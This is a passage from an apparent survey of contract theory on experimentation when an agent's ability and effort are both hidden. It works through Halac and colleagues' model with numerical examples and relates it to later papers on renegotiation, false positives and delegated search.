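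| 0.341 to 0.381 | 2 | 0.288 | 0.104 |
| 0.381 to 0.40 | 1 | 0.160 | 0.060 |
| Above 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the principal excludes the low type, although his work would produce a surplus of 0.0951. To get even one period of work from him she must pay 0.75 for a success, and a high type who takes that offer gains 0.24 × 0.75 − 0.12 = 0.06. That is more than the 0.04 that the low type's first period is worth.

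Excluding the less able agent also removes the able agent's rent, as Halac and colleagues clarified in 2017, so an able agent gains from being rare. His rent is 0.180 when able agents are a small minority and zero when they make up more than 40% of agents.

When μ0 is below 0.107, the low type works for the efficient five periods, but only because the principal can't shorten the contract by part of a period.

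### What learning contributes

Halac and colleagues also solve the example without learning, by setting β0 = 1 so that both parties know the project is good and keeping everything else the same. Failure then doesn't change their beliefs about the project, and either type should keep working until he succeeds or reaches some fixed final date.

The extra surplus from a low type's work is now 0.080 in period 1, 0.064 in period 2 and 0.051 in period 3. The extra rent is 0.060, 0.042 and 0.029. Both shrink because a later period matters only if the agent hasn't yet succeeded. The probability of not succeeding in a given period is 0.8 for a low type and 0.7 for a high type posing as one. The surplus therefore falls by 20% each period and the rent by 30%, so the ratio of surplus to rent rises.

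If it is worth having the low type work in one period, it is worth having him work in every later one. So the principal either lets him work until the final date, which is efficient, or excludes him. With μ0 = 0.3, every period is worth adding. With μ0 = 0.6, the first period loses money and the later ones make money, so she excludes him if the project has to end within three periods and otherwise lets him work to the end.

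Learning changes this because it drives the surplus from further work by the low type to zero. After enough failures, his work is barely worth the effort, but his contract still creates rent for a high type. The principal therefore stops him early instead of having him work the whole time or not at all.

The claim that the inefficiency requires hidden ability, hidden effort and learning together needs qualifying, because learning isn't always necessary. If the principal can see either ability or effort, she always gets the whole surplus. If only learning is removed, she may not. In the example with no learning and a distant final date, the high type still earns a rent of 0.2, so the principal earns 0.40 out of a surplus of 0.46. If more than two thirds of agents are high types, she excludes the low type, which is inefficient even without learning. Learning is necessary only for the intermediate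 outcome, in which a low type gets some work but too little.

Halac and colleagues show that if the principal excludes the low type when the project is certainly good, so that there is nothing to learn, she also excludes him at every lower β0. In the example, the share of high types at which she starts to exclude him falls from two thirds to 0.40 as β0 falls from 1 to 0.8.

### How the stopping time responds

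Halac and colleagues prove that a higher β0 or λL never shortens the low type's contract length, TL, and that a higher c or μ0 never lengthens it, provided that the high type should still work longer than the low type. Under the same condition, a higher λH can shorten or lengthen the contract.

The principal wants more work from the low type when β0 is higher. A higher β0 makes the low type's work more valuable and lets the principal pay him a smaller bonus, which reduces the rent. But ability matters only on a good project, so a higher β0 also gives a high type more opportunities to profit from his ability, which raises the rent. In the formula, these two effects on the rent cancel exactly in the first period, and the smaller bonus matters more in every later one. In the example, lowering β0 from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts the efficient length of the low type's contract from five periods to two, and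 the length the principal chooses from three to zero.

The low type also gets a longer contract when he is more able. He produces more, and because his ability is closer to the high type's, a high type gains less by posing as him. Raising λL from 0.20 to 0.22 leaves the efficient length at five periods but raises the length the principal chooses from three to four.

The cost of work shows how sharply the second best can respond.

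| Cost of a period of work | Efficient periods for the low type | Periods the principal chooses | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.13 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.14 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An increase of a twelfth in the cost of work removes one period from the efficient plan and two from the actual one. The shortfall first rises with cost and then falls, since an excluded agent has nothing more to lose. It can also go either way with β0, λL and λH. In one of Halac and colleagues' examples, λL is 0.10, λH is 0.12 and c is 0.06. If 30% of agents are high types, raising β0 from 0.85 to 0.89 shrinks the shortfall from two periods to one. If 70% are, the same change widens it from 13 periods to 14, because extending the low type's contract is so expensive that the principal barely responds. (These figures come from the formulas. The appendix prints slightly different stopping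 times, but the shortfall changes in the same directions.)

### A better high type

The effect of λH is the hardest to guess. A more able impostor has a larger advantage in any period he works, which raises the rent. But he also tends to succeed sooner, so he is less likely to collect rent in the later periods. A higher λH therefore makes the early periods of the low type's contract more expensive for the principal and can make the late ones cheaper.

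In an example from Halac and colleagues, β0 is 0.95, c is 0.215, δ is 0.8 and λL is 0.25, and one agent in ten is a high type. The table shows how much adding each period to the low type's contract changes the principal's profit, in dollars before discounting, if a success is worth $1 million.

| λH | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Periods she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3,050 | 3,150 | 1,750 | −110 | 3 |
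| 0.50 | −1,250 | 1,840 | 1,570 | 80 | 4 |
| 0.55 | −5,550 | 970 | 1,730 | 440 | 0 |

When λH rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the fourth period becomes just worth adding and the first starts to lose money. The principal can't include the fourth period without the first, but the gains from the later periods more than cover the loss. At 0.55 the gains no longer cover it, so she excludes the low type.

The appendix gives the low type's efficient stopping time in this example as five periods, but the paper's formula gives four. The high type should stop after six, five and five periods in the three cases, so if the low type's time were five, the result would not cover two of the cases meant to illustrate it. With the correct figure of four, the result covers all three, and the low type isn't stopped early when λH is 0.50.

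Discounting scales each period's gain or loss without changing its sign, so it does not affect TL in the running example, where the early periods gain money and the later ones lose it. When the first period loses money and later periods have to recover it, an impatient principal puts less weight on the recovery. With λH at 0.50, she would exclude the low type if δ were 0.4 instead of 0.8.

### Fewer successes from better agents

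Halac and colleagues predict less experimentation, fewer successes and more unequal success rates when both ability and effort are hidden than when only one is. In the running example, a high type works for six periods in either case and succeeds with probability 0.706. If only ability or only effort is hidden, a low type works for five periods and succeeds with probability 0.538, so the average success rate is 0.588 and the gap between the types is 0.168. If both are hidden, the low type works for only three periods and succeeds with probability 0.390, so the average falls to 0.485 and the gap widens to 0.315.

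In the model, a better pool of agents can produce fewer successes. When 10% of agents are high types, the low type works for five periods and the average success rate is 0.555. When 41% are high types, the principal excludes the low type and the average success rate is 0.289. The rate doesn't return to 0.555 until almost 79% of agents are high types.

The principal's profit rises from 0.096 to 0.115, because she gains more from charging able agents the full price than she loses by turning the less able ones away. If nothing were hidden, a better pool would always raise the rate of success.

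Improving the high type alone can have the same effect. In the example where λH varies, raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 improves one agent in ten, but the average success rate drops from 0.68 to 0.09 because the principal stops offering work to the other nine. Her profit rises slightly, from 0.034 to 0.037. The drop in success is so large because a low type in this example is only just worth employing. At λH = 0.50, his four periods of work add about $1,000 to her profit on a success worth $1 million, so a small change is enough to make her stop employing him.

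Li's *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* has a related reversal in a model without hidden ability, where the principal shortens research when the work is more informative. In both models, an improvement that would raise the surplus if nothing were hidden also raises the rent the principal has to pay for long projects, so she shortens them.

Halac and colleagues conclude that a higher rate of innovation is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of better underlying conditions. They suggest that farmers in developing countries may adopt new technologies so slowly partly because the firms that contract with them end trials early to limit rents.

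Early endings alone wouldn't support that explanation, because they also occur when the agent can't pay a fee. If the principal in the running example knew the agent's ability but he couldn't pay a fee, she would stop the low type after three periods, as she does when ability is hidden. But she would also stop the high type after three periods instead of six, and the gap between their success rates would be 0.135, narrower than the efficient gap of 0.168. When ability is hidden, the high type still works for all six periods, so the gap widens. A researcher could therefore tell the two explanations apart by comparing how long able and less able agents work, but would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on which contract each agent chose.

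## When the able agent should stop first

The method used so far to derive the payments works only if the high type should work longer than the low type. At a cost of 0.12 per period, he should work one period longer. If the cost falls to 0.10, the low type should work for up to seven periods and the high type for up to six, so the method no longer works.

The difficulty starts when the high type's chance of success falls below the low type's. This happens in period 7, when the high type's chance drops to 0.0960, from 0.1206 in period 6, and the low type's is 0.1024. At a cost of 0.12 the low type's efficient plan ends before period 7, but at 0.10 it includes that period.

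### An imitator who quits early

Suppose the cost is 0.10 and the principal wants the low type to work for up to seven periods. With δ = 1, the smallest constant bonus that keeps him working is 0.10 / 0.1024 = 0.977, and she can charge him 0.161 at signing.

An imitator, a high type who takes this contract, expects 0.1206 × 0.977 = 0.118 from working in period 6, so he works. In period 7 he expects 0.0960 × 0.977 = 0.094, which is less than his cost, so he quits after six periods, while the low type works for a seventh.

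The earlier shortcut therefore fails, because it assumes that a high type who takes the low type's contract works to the end of it. Under that assumption his rent is 0.1709, and the principal would design the high type's own contract to give him exactly that. But he can get 0.1728 from the low type's contract by quitting after six periods, so he would choose the low type's contract instead.

The error is small, about $1,800 if a success is worth $1 million, but it can also lead her to choose the wrong length. The seventh period adds 0.0010 to the low type's surplus and 0.0110 to the high type's rent, which she would calculate as 0.0092 if she wrongly assumed that he works throughout. She should include the seventh period only if at most 8.1% of agents are high types, but under the false assumption she would include it at up to 9.6%.

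Without the shortcut, the principal's problem is circular again, because the imitator's plan depends on the payments she is choosing. In a seven-period contract, he has 128 possible plans.

### An imitator who skips a period

Halac and colleagues use a three-period example to show how irregular his response can be. The project is good with probability 0.86, work costs 0.1 per period, and the low and high types have abilities of 0.75 and 0.95. The low type should work for three periods and the high type for two, because two failures make such an able agent almost certain that the project is bad. High types are rare enough that the principal wants the low type to work all three periods.

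Under the best contract for the low type, the imitator works in two of the three periods, and the discount factor determines which two. The table gives the charges for failure that follow from the paper's conditions.

| Discount factor | Charge after period 1 | Charge after period 2 | Charge after period 3 | Imitator's best plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.224 | 0.481 | Work in 1 and 2, or in 1 and 3 |
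| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.481 | Work in 1 and 3, or in 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.481 | Work in any two |

In the first row, an agent who postpones a period's work saves (1 − δ) × c, or 0.05. A charge of 0.110 after period 2 would just stop the low type from postponing, since he has a 0.454 chance of avoiding it by working. The imitator is much more pessimistic after one failure and has only a 0.223 chance of avoiding the charge by working, so he would idle in period 2 and work in period 3.

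An imitator who idles is certain to fail, whereas a low type who works on a good project usually succeeds, so a larger charge after period 2 hurts the imitator more. The principal raises this charge to 0.224, at which point the imitator no longer gains by idling. She lowers the first charge from 0.078 to 0.063 to keep the low type's incentive in period 1 unchanged.

If the parties are more patient, she has to cut the first charge by a larger proportion to offset any given proportional rise in the second. At a discount factor of about 0.573, the first charge becomes so small that the imitator is also willing to idle in period 1. Above that discount factor, she cannot raise the second charge as far, and working in periods 1 and 2 is no longer one of his best plans. That plan is again one of his best when the discount factor is exactly 1, because then he doesn't care when he works.

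Working in period 1, skipping period 2 and working in period 3 is the only plan that is best for the imitator at every discount factor. Halac and colleagues found no rule that narrows down his plans when the parties discount, so they could not describe the best contract in general.

### The solution without discounting

When δ = 1, Halac and colleagues solve the problem completely. The low type's best contract has a single charge, due only if he has not succeeded by the deadline. An equivalent contract charges him a price at signing and pays the same bonus for success at any date. The high type's contract can take the same form, lasts for the efficient number of periods and leaves him a rent. As they clarified later, this assumes that the low type gets some work.

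The proof uses the fact that postponing work saves nothing when δ = 1, so delay matters only if it changes the charges the agent pays. The argument has three steps.

1. In a best contract, there is no period in which the imitator always prefers to idle. If there were, the principal could raise the charge for that period and lower the previous one, as in the three-period example, and reduce his rent.
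2. The imitator therefore always has a best plan in which he works for some number of consecutive periods and then quits. Showing this takes most of the proof.
3. He must also be willing to postpone his last period of work to any later date in the contract. If he is, the charges he would pay in the meantime must be zero. A similar argument, working backward, removes the charges in earlier periods.

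A formula in the supplementary appendix gives the final charge and the number of periods the imitator works, based on the number of periods the low type is to work. In the running example at a cost of 0.10, the principal only has to compare eight contracts for the low type, lasting zero to seven periods. The table shows the best offers for two shares of high types.

| | 30% high types | 5% high types |
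|---|---|---|
| Low type's price at signing | 0.105 | 0.161 |
| Low type's bonus and deadline | 0.881, within six periods | 0.977, within seven periods |
| High type's price at signing | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| High type's bonus and deadline | 1, within six periods | 1, within six periods |

When 30% of agents are high types, the principal stops the low type at the crossing point. An imitator would work for all six periods, so the old shortcut gives the right answer for this contract. When only 5% are high types, she lets the low type work for seven periods, which is the efficient length but runs past the crossing point. The high type then pays more for a larger bonus and has less time to earn it.

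In the 30% case, both types stop after six periods, although the low type should work for a seventh. The high type succeeds with probability 0.706, and stopping early lowers the low type's probability from 0.632 to 0.590. Halac and colleagues note that the gap in success rates is wider than is efficient even when the gap in working times is narrower, as it is here.

### When the final charge exceeds what effort requires

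The principal should sometimes give the low type more incentive than he needs when the high type should stop first, but never when the high type should work longer.

Raising the final charge, along with the advance that compensates the low type for it, helps whichever agent is less likely to fail. This is usually the able agent imitating the low type. In the seven-period contract above, he works for only six periods but fails on a good project with probability 0.118, compared with 0.210 for the low type. A larger charge would raise his rent, so the principal keeps it at 0.977.

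But an imitator who quits early can be more likely to fail than the low type. Suppose β0 = 0.5, the abilities are 0.25 and 0.30, and work costs 0.06. The low type should work for five periods and the high type for four. A final charge of 0.999 keeps the low type working for all five. Under that charge, a high-type imitator quits after four, and on a good project he fails with probability 0.2401, slightly above the low type's 0.2373.

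The principal can now reduce the able agent's rent by raising the charge. At a charge of 1.033 he also becomes willing to work in the fifth period, which would cut his chance of failing to 0.168. Raising it further would benefit him, so she stops there. In the equivalent bonus contract, she pays 1.033 for a success that is worth only 1 to her and recovers the difference through a higher price at signing.

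In general, the final charge is the larger of two amounts:

- c / (chance of success of a low type in the last period of his contract);
- c / (chance of success of an imitator in the last period he works).

The first amount keeps the low type working to the end, and the second keeps the imitator working until he is no more likely to fail than the low type.

In this example, the extra charge lowers the rent by only about 0.00005, and the principal would want the low type to work in the fifth period only if fewer than 1% of agents were high types.

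The extra charge also disappears as periods become shorter. After a run of failures, an agent's belief is lower if a good project was less likely to fail for that long. If time is continuous and the contract runs past the crossing, the imitator quits when his chance of success has fallen to the low type's chance at the deadline. Since he is abler, his belief must then be lower than the low type's, so a good project was less likely to keep failing under him.

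With discrete periods, the low type decides at the start of his last period whether to work, and a failure in that period lowers his belief further. In the example, his belief falls from 0.240 to 0.192, just below the 0.194 at which the imitator quit. Shorter periods make this last drop smaller, until it is too small to reverse the order.

### The case with discounting

If the parties discount the future and the high type should stop no later than the low type, nobody appears to have described the best contract in general. The result on stopping times still holds, because its proof allows for every plan the imitator might follow. However, it isn't known whether the low type's periods of work are always consecutive.

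The gap is less serious for a particular project. Once the principal has fixed the periods in which the low type will work, the payoff from each of the imitator's plans is linear in the payments, so a computer can check all the plans and find the payments that leave the imitator the least. The solution without discounting is also a good guide when the parties are patient, since Halac and colleagues find that the best contract changes continuously with the discount factor. In the three-period example, the first two charges are close to zero at δ = 0.9.

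Later papers that combine hidden information with hidden effort avoid this case. *Dynamic Moral Hazard with Adverse Selection*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues, uses continuous time and derives explicit formulas for the best pair of contracts. In both this paper and its published version, *Funding the Real Deal*, the agent's effort and its cost are hidden. The agent knows that a breakthrough is possible, so failure doesn't make him pessimistic. The better agent differs only in having a lower cost, so he never has a reason to stop first.

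Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026), in *Rewarding success and failure*, include learning but set the discount factor to one. Their two types differ in initial optimism but learn at the same speed, so the more optimistic type stays more optimistic as long as both work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies an agent who chooses which approaches to try, and leaves the case where ability is also hidden to Halac and colleagues.

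*Dynamics of Contract Design with Screening* addresses the circularity with a continuous-time method. As the contract proceeds, the principal tracks both what an honest agent can still expect to earn and what an agent who misreported his type can still expect to earn, which is called the temptation value. The contract depends on both amounts, so she solves for the payments and the imitator's response together. To apply this method to an uncertain project, she would also have to track the imitator's belief about the project, which depends on how much he has secretly worked.

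## Which assumptions the result depends on

The contracts described so far rest on several assumptions. The agent can pay the principal, everyone sees a success when it happens, and the agent's private information is his ability, which takes one of two levels. Both parties are risk-neutral, the principal keeps to the contract, the agent decides only whether to work, and a success is always genuine.

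### When the agent cannot pay

Limited liability makes the principal stop both types earlier than is efficient, even when she knows each agent's type. Halac and colleagues add hidden ability, assuming that nobody discounts the future and that it is efficient for the high type to work longer than the low type. They prove that neither type works longer than is efficient and that the low type never works longer than the high type.

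The proof is simpler than the one without limited liability. An agent who works past his efficient stopping time needs a bonus above 1, so the principal loses money on every success and can't recover the loss by charging the agent at signing. The low type's contract also can't last longer than the high type's. If it did, the principal could offer both agents the low type's contract. The high type would then work longer, which is efficient, and would earn no more than he could have earned by choosing that contract before.

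The table applies their formulas to the running example. Nobody pays to sign.

| Chance that the agent is a high type (μ0) | Low type's periods | High type's periods | Low type's rent | High type's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.087 | 3 | 5 | 0.0195 | 0.157 |
| 0.087 to 0.423 | 2 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.110 |
| 0.423 to 0.660 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Above 0.660 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.035 |

When the agent cannot pay the principal and μ0 = 0.3, the principal can offer 0.788 for a success within two periods or 0.739 for a success within four. The low type needs at least 0.75 to work even once, so he would not work under the four-period offer. The high type expects 0.110 from either. The principal earns 0.0904, compared with 0.1017 when the agent can pay, and the average success rate is 0.384, compared with 0.485.

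Hidden ability lengthens the high type's contract here. If the principal knew his ability and he couldn't pay her, she would stop him after three periods, because a fourth would raise his rent from 0.035 to 0.081. When his ability is hidden, she has to leave him a rent of 0.110 to keep him from taking the low type's offer. That is enough to motivate four periods of work, so adding the fourth doesn't raise his rent.

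Under limited liability, the principal also excludes the low type only when the share of high types exceeds 0.66, instead of 0.40 when the agent can pay. Exclusion saves her less because the high type still keeps a rent of 0.035, whereas excluding the low type removes the high type's whole rent if the agent can pay.

Halac and colleagues originally stated in their appendix that the low type earns a rent whenever he gets any work. Their 2017 correction limits this to contracts of more than one period. His rent comes from the dynamic agency effect, which requires a later period in which he could earn something. In a one-period contract, a bonus of 0.75 just covers his effort, as in the third row of the table.

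A milder rule would let the principal take back up to what she has already paid the agent, as when a publisher reclaims an advance. Halac and colleagues conjecture that similar conclusions hold under such a rule. Without discounting, the two rules are equivalent, because only the agent's total pay in each outcome matters and both rules allow any nonnegative total. The conjecture remains open with discounting.

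### When only the agent sees a success

A developer might finish the algorithm but hide it until the payment for it rises. Halac and colleagues consider an agent who alone sees a success but can prove it whenever he likes. The principal gets the value of the success only when the agent discloses it.

The agent would delay reporting a success if next period's bonus, after discounting, were larger than today's. The low type's bonuses never rise that fast. At δ = 0.9 he would lose 0.075 by holding back a success from period 1 to period 2, and at δ = 1 he would gain nothing. The principal can therefore use the same contracts and earn the same profit as when she sees the success herself. Halac and colleagues prove this for every menu they derive, including the one for the case without discounting in which the high type should stop before the low type.

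Some contracts that motivate effort when the principal sees successes fail when she can't. Suppose nobody discounts and a high type has a two-period contract that pays 0.70 for a success in period 1 and 1 for a success in period 2. If the principal sees successes, he works in both periods, because that is worth 0.125 to him and idling first is worth 0.12. If she can't see them, he will hide a period-1 success until period 2 and collect 1 instead of 0.70. Private success therefore narrows the principal's choice of contracts for the high type.

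The result requires proof of success. If the principal had to take the agent's word for it, the agent could claim the bonus without working. Private findings that fall short of success are also harder to deal with, as in Li's model, because reporting one lowers the agent's bonus.

### When the secret is not ability

Agents may differ in how hard they find the work, or in how much they know about the project. Halac and colleagues note that in both variants the better type should always work longer. This rules out the hard case, in which he stops first, so their method for the easier case applies. They don't work out the contracts, but the two variants behave quite differently in the running example.

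The two agents in the earlier example succeed equally often, but their work costs 0.12 and 0.10 per period. When the principal could see their work and 30% of agents had the lower cost, she stopped the higher-cost agent after four periods instead of five to reduce the lower-cost agent's rent.

When the agents' cost is hidden instead of their ability, hiding their effort as well changes neither the rent nor the stopping time. The cheaper agent will work in every period of any contract that keeps the costlier one working. If he poses as the costlier agent, he therefore gets the same pay on average as that agent and saves 0.02 per period, however the principal arranges the payments. The costlier agent's bonuses need not follow any particular path, because a larger bonus with a higher price at signing leaves the cheaper agent's rent unchanged. So two of the main findings about hidden ability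 fail here, namely that the loss requires hidden effort as well and that the low type's pay schedule is essentially unique.

Both findings still hold when agents differ in their private beliefs about the project rather than in ability. Suppose two agents each have a 0.2 chance of success per period if the project is good, and work costs each of them 0.12 per period. Based on private information, the first believes the project is good with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. It is efficient for the first to work for up to nine periods and the second for up to five. If the principal could observe their work, she could pay each agent 0.12 per period worked and keep the whole surplus.

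When effort is hidden, the optimist can imitate the less optimistic agent. Before starting, he decides at random to idle throughout with probability 1/9 and otherwise to work normally. The chance that the project is good and he works on it is then 0.8, so every outcome is as likely for him as for the other agent. He does less work for the same expected pay, so he must earn a rent. Under the best four-period contract for the other agent, the rent is 0.065. If 30% of agents are optimists, the principal again stops the less optimistic agents after four periods instead of five.

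The hard case might return in the cost variant if agents could choose how hard to work in each period, because an agent with a lower cost would generally work harder and so learn faster from failure. Halac and colleagues point this out but leave the problem unsolved.

### More than two abilities

The finding that hidden ability alone or hidden effort alone costs the principal nothing holds for any number of ability levels. The results for both problems together cover only two levels. Halac and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold in extensions of the model, but do not prove it.

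Part of the paper's argument carries over. Any agent can match a less able agent's odds of success by working only some of the time, so rents can't fall as ability rises. But the paper's way of keeping the low type out of the high type's contract works only for the most able agent.

To see why, add a middle type with a success chance of 0.25, who should also work for six periods. Suppose the principal wants to keep the low type out of the middle type's contract, so she raises the repayment due after six failures by 1. The middle type fails all six times with probability 0.342, so she raises his advance by 0.342 to compensate him. On average, the change makes the contract worth 0.067 less to a low type but 0.048 more to a high type, who fails less often. With two types, the principal can deter the low type from taking the high type's contract without attracting a higher type, because there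 isn't one. With three, she has to balance deterring the low type against attracting the high type, and the lengths of all the contracts become linked.

### When the agent dislikes risk

In the benchmark, hidden effort alone costs the principal nothing, but this no longer holds if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose the principal knows the agent is a low type and wants one period of work. The agent's utility is the logarithm of his wealth, he starts with wealth of 1, and the work lowers his utility by 0.12. If she can see him work, she pays him a flat 0.127.

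If the principal can't see whether the agent works, she has to reward success. He can succeed only if he works, and then with probability 0.16, so a success has to raise his utility by 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. That takes a payment of 1.117, which is more than the success is worth to her. She would not hire him, although his work is worth 0.16 and would cost her only 0.127 if she could see it. A much wealthier agent would need less compensation for the risk, so the loss would be smaller.

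Risk aversion also makes it expensive to deter the low type with a large repayment, because the high type would want compensation for the risk of having to make it. The theory therefore doesn't carry over directly to risk-averse agents.

In *Optimal contracts under competition when uncertainty from adverse selection and moral hazard*, Packham (2018) studies a different kind of work, in which risk-averse agents of different hidden types control the average growth of an output that also fluctuates at random. The best menu consists of linear contracts, which pay a fixed sum plus a constant share of the final output. Packham shows that this remains true when the types have different outside options, as they would if other employers were competing for them. The model has no uncertain project to abandon, so it doesn't address how early the less able agent should stop.

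### When the parties can change the contract

The principal's commitment matters most after the low type's third failure in the running example. The low type's contract ends there, although he still believes the project is good with probability 0.67. A fourth period and, if necessary, a fifth would add 0.018 to the surplus on average. His choice of contract has also revealed his type, so both parties would gain by abandoning the contract and continuing.

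If everyone expects the principal to extend the low type's contract, the three-period contract is in effect a five-period one, and the bonus must be large enough for five periods from the start. The high type's rent rises from 0.137 to 0.180, and the principal's profit falls from 0.1017 to 0.0965. She might do better with a contract that leaves her unsure which type she is dealing with, because she could not then safely offer the low type an extension. Halac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that she can commit to the original contract.

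Courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, propose a contract that makes such a clause unnecessary. They use Fudenberg and Tirole's 1990 model, in which a risk-averse agent chooses between high and low effort once. After he has chosen but before the result is known, the principal would like to replace his risky pay with a safe wage. An agent who expects this has no reason to choose high effort.

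Their contract works as follows.

1. If the principal proposes new terms, the agent can secretly report this to the contract, for example to a computer program that executes it.
2. The program then tosses a fair coin, which either improves or worsens his pay under the original contract, and tells only him the result.
3. If the coin has improved his pay, he keeps the original contract. If it has worsened his pay, he accepts the new terms.
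4. The principal can't see the coin, so any new offer is too expensive for her. She makes none, and the agent works as he would if she could commit.

The messages have to stay secret for as long as the parties might renegotiate, then become verifiable when the contract pays out. Attar and colleagues show that existing tools for blockchain contracts can do this. They also extend the result to unlimited rounds of renegotiation. But the agent in their model doesn't learn by working and has no hidden ability, so the scheme would need a new proof before it could support the early deadline in the low type's contract.

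Gretschko and Wambach study hidden types in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*. Their principal sees which terms a privately informed agent has chosen and can then propose new offers, as often as she likes and at no cost. They characterise the outcomes that neither side would want to renegotiate further, and apply the method to agents whose types form a continuous range. In a long-term contract for an uncertain project, the principal faces the same temptation to offer new terms once the low type has revealed himself, but the method has not yet been extended to an agent whose beliefs depend on hidden work.

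### When the agent chooses what to try

In all the models above, the agent's hidden choice is whether to work. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, he always works, but chooses whether to keep pursuing the approaches he already has or incur a cost to think of a new one. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and he can't tell which. Only a valid approach can lead to success, and it does so more quickly if the problem is easy. At first, nobody knows whether the problem is easy or hard.

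An investor supports the agent and promises him a share of the value of success, which may change over time. The agent bears the whole cost of each new approach and gets only part of the benefit, so he tries too few and spends too long on each.

If the difficulty is known, the investor's best contract gives the agent a share that falls over time. An approach that he adds early raises the chance of success in every later period, so she wants to reward him most for adding approaches early. The share falls towards the cost of a new approach divided by the chance that it is valid. Below that level, he would not look for new approaches. With a cost of 0.5 and a chance of 0.85, the limit is 0.59. If the investor can't commit to future shares, she offers the same share throughout.

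Funding models such as Hörner and Samuelson's also make the future less attractive, but they do so because the agent benefits from the funding and therefore wants the project to last, whereas here both parties want success as soon as possible.

Learning has the opposite effect. When the agent has a single approach that everyone knows to be valid, and he secretly chooses how much to work on it, his share never falls while he is working. The same effect raises the low type's bonus in Halac and colleagues' contract.

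When both forces are present, the share can fall, rise and fall again, as in an example where the problem is almost certainly easy but success would come 60 times more slowly if it were hard. The investor first treats the problem as easy and lets the share fall. As failures accumulate, she raises it to keep the discouraged agent looking for new approaches, and eventually she lets it fall again.

These results cover only contracts under which the agent keeps adding approaches gradually, so they exclude contracts with deadlines. They also assume that the investor can offer the agent only a share. If the agent could pay for the project at the start, she could sell it to him, and he would choose the efficient number of approaches. The results imply that, in a model with hidden ability, a rising bonus is the right prediction when the agent decides how much to work, but may be wrong when he decides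 what to work on.

### When a success may be false

The running example assumes that every success is real. Many firms, however, judge a new feature by a short test on some of their users, and a worthless feature sometimes passes by luck. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a firm should pay an engineer when this can happen.

The feature has either a default value, which both sides know, or an alternative value, which only the engineer knows. He decides whether to run one test, at a cost to both him and the firm. The firm launches the feature if the measured result exceeds a fixed threshold. It can pay him a bonus for a launch, a share of the feature's long-run value, or both. If the feature turns out to be harmful, his share of the loss is capped.

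If the agent could bear any loss, a share of the long-run value would be enough on its own to give him the right incentives. Suppose the test costs him 1 and the firm 3. With a quarter share, he bears a quarter of the costs and gets a quarter of the gains, so he runs the test exactly when it is worthwhile overall. The firm keeps three quarters of the surplus without knowing what he knows. The same share works under limited liability if the test makes no errors, because harmful features never launch.

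It can fail when tests are noisy and the engineer's losses are limited. If a harmful feature launches by luck, he pays less than his share of the damage, so he may run tests that aren't worth their cost. This resembles Halac and colleagues' result, in which two problems together do harm that neither does alone. Liu and colleagues use a different standard of success, though. They look for the contract that guarantees the firm the largest fraction of the full surplus whatever the engineer knows, rather than the one that earns the most on average.

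Their results also support using a launch bonus, even though it seems to encourage engineers to test weak features and hope for luck. If the default value is zero, a launch bonus with no share is the best contract, whatever the limit on losses. As the feature's value rises, a bonus pays the engineer more only because a launch becomes more likely, while a share also pays him more for each launch. The bonus therefore leaves more of the gain with the firm.

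False launches do little damage at the usual threshold, where the firm launches only if the result is at least 1.96 standard deviations of the noise above zero. A harmful feature rarely passes, and a very harmful one almost never does. By the model's formulas, the average loss from false launches is at most 0.4% of one standard deviation per test. In the cases that Liu and colleagues solve for a single alternative value, the limit on losses changes the best contract only if the test is worthwhile by less than this amount under the default value. The limit matters more when the threshold is lower.

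The model has a single test, so it doesn't show how false successes would change a long contract. For a rough idea, suppose that in the running example a period of work on a bad project produced a false success with probability 0.025, and the principal paid the low type's bonus of 0.834 for it. An agent who was sure the project was bad would expect to earn 0.021 from a period of work that costs him 0.12, so he would stop. He would continue only if false successes were about six times as common or the work cost him about a sixth as much. False successes are therefore a greater threat when effort costs the agent little, as it often does for an engineer who can run one more test.

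## Hidden knowledge and hidden effort in other contracting models

A developer who keeps failing may be attempting something impossible, whereas a recruiter will eventually find a candidate, and the question is how good a candidate to hold out for. Ulbricht (2016), in *Optimal delegated search with adverse selection and moral hazard*, found much the same interaction between hidden knowledge and hidden effort when a principal delegates this kind of search. The principal loses nothing if only one of the two is present, but with both she ends the search too early.

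### Searching unseen

In Ulbricht's model, the agent collects offers one at a time and bears a cost c for each. Every offer comes from the same distribution. The agent knows this distribution when he signs the contract, but the principal doesn't. She can't see how many offers he collects or turns down, only the value of the one he hands over.

The efficient rule is to keep searching until an offer beats a target x*, which solves

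c = average of max(x − x*, 0).

The right-hand side is the average gain from one more offer x over an offer already worth x*. Because the distribution never changes, the target stays the same after any number of poor offers.

In Ulbricht's illustration, offers are worth between 0 and 1, and the chance that one exceeds x is (1 − x)^(1/θ). The agent knows θ, which is higher in better markets, but the principal knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 4. If each offer costs 0.1, the efficient target is 0.72 in an ordinary market with θ = 2, where the average offer is worth 0.67, and 0.81 in a strong market with θ = 4, where the average offer is worth 0.80.

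If the principal can see the search, she pays 0.1 for each offer. The agent then breaks even whatever he does and has no reason to misdescribe the market. If she knows the market but can't see the search, she pays a fixed bonus for any offer above the target. In the ordinary market, an offer exceeds the target of 0.72 with probability 0.531, so a bonus of 0.188 just covers, on average, the 0.1 cost of collecting an offer.

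This bonus works even if the agent is poor or risk-averse, which was not true in the developer's case. The agent's chance of success never changes, so he breaks even on every offer and gains nothing by waiting. The principal therefore has no rent to recover through a fee. The agent also eventually reaches the target, so his pay is certain.

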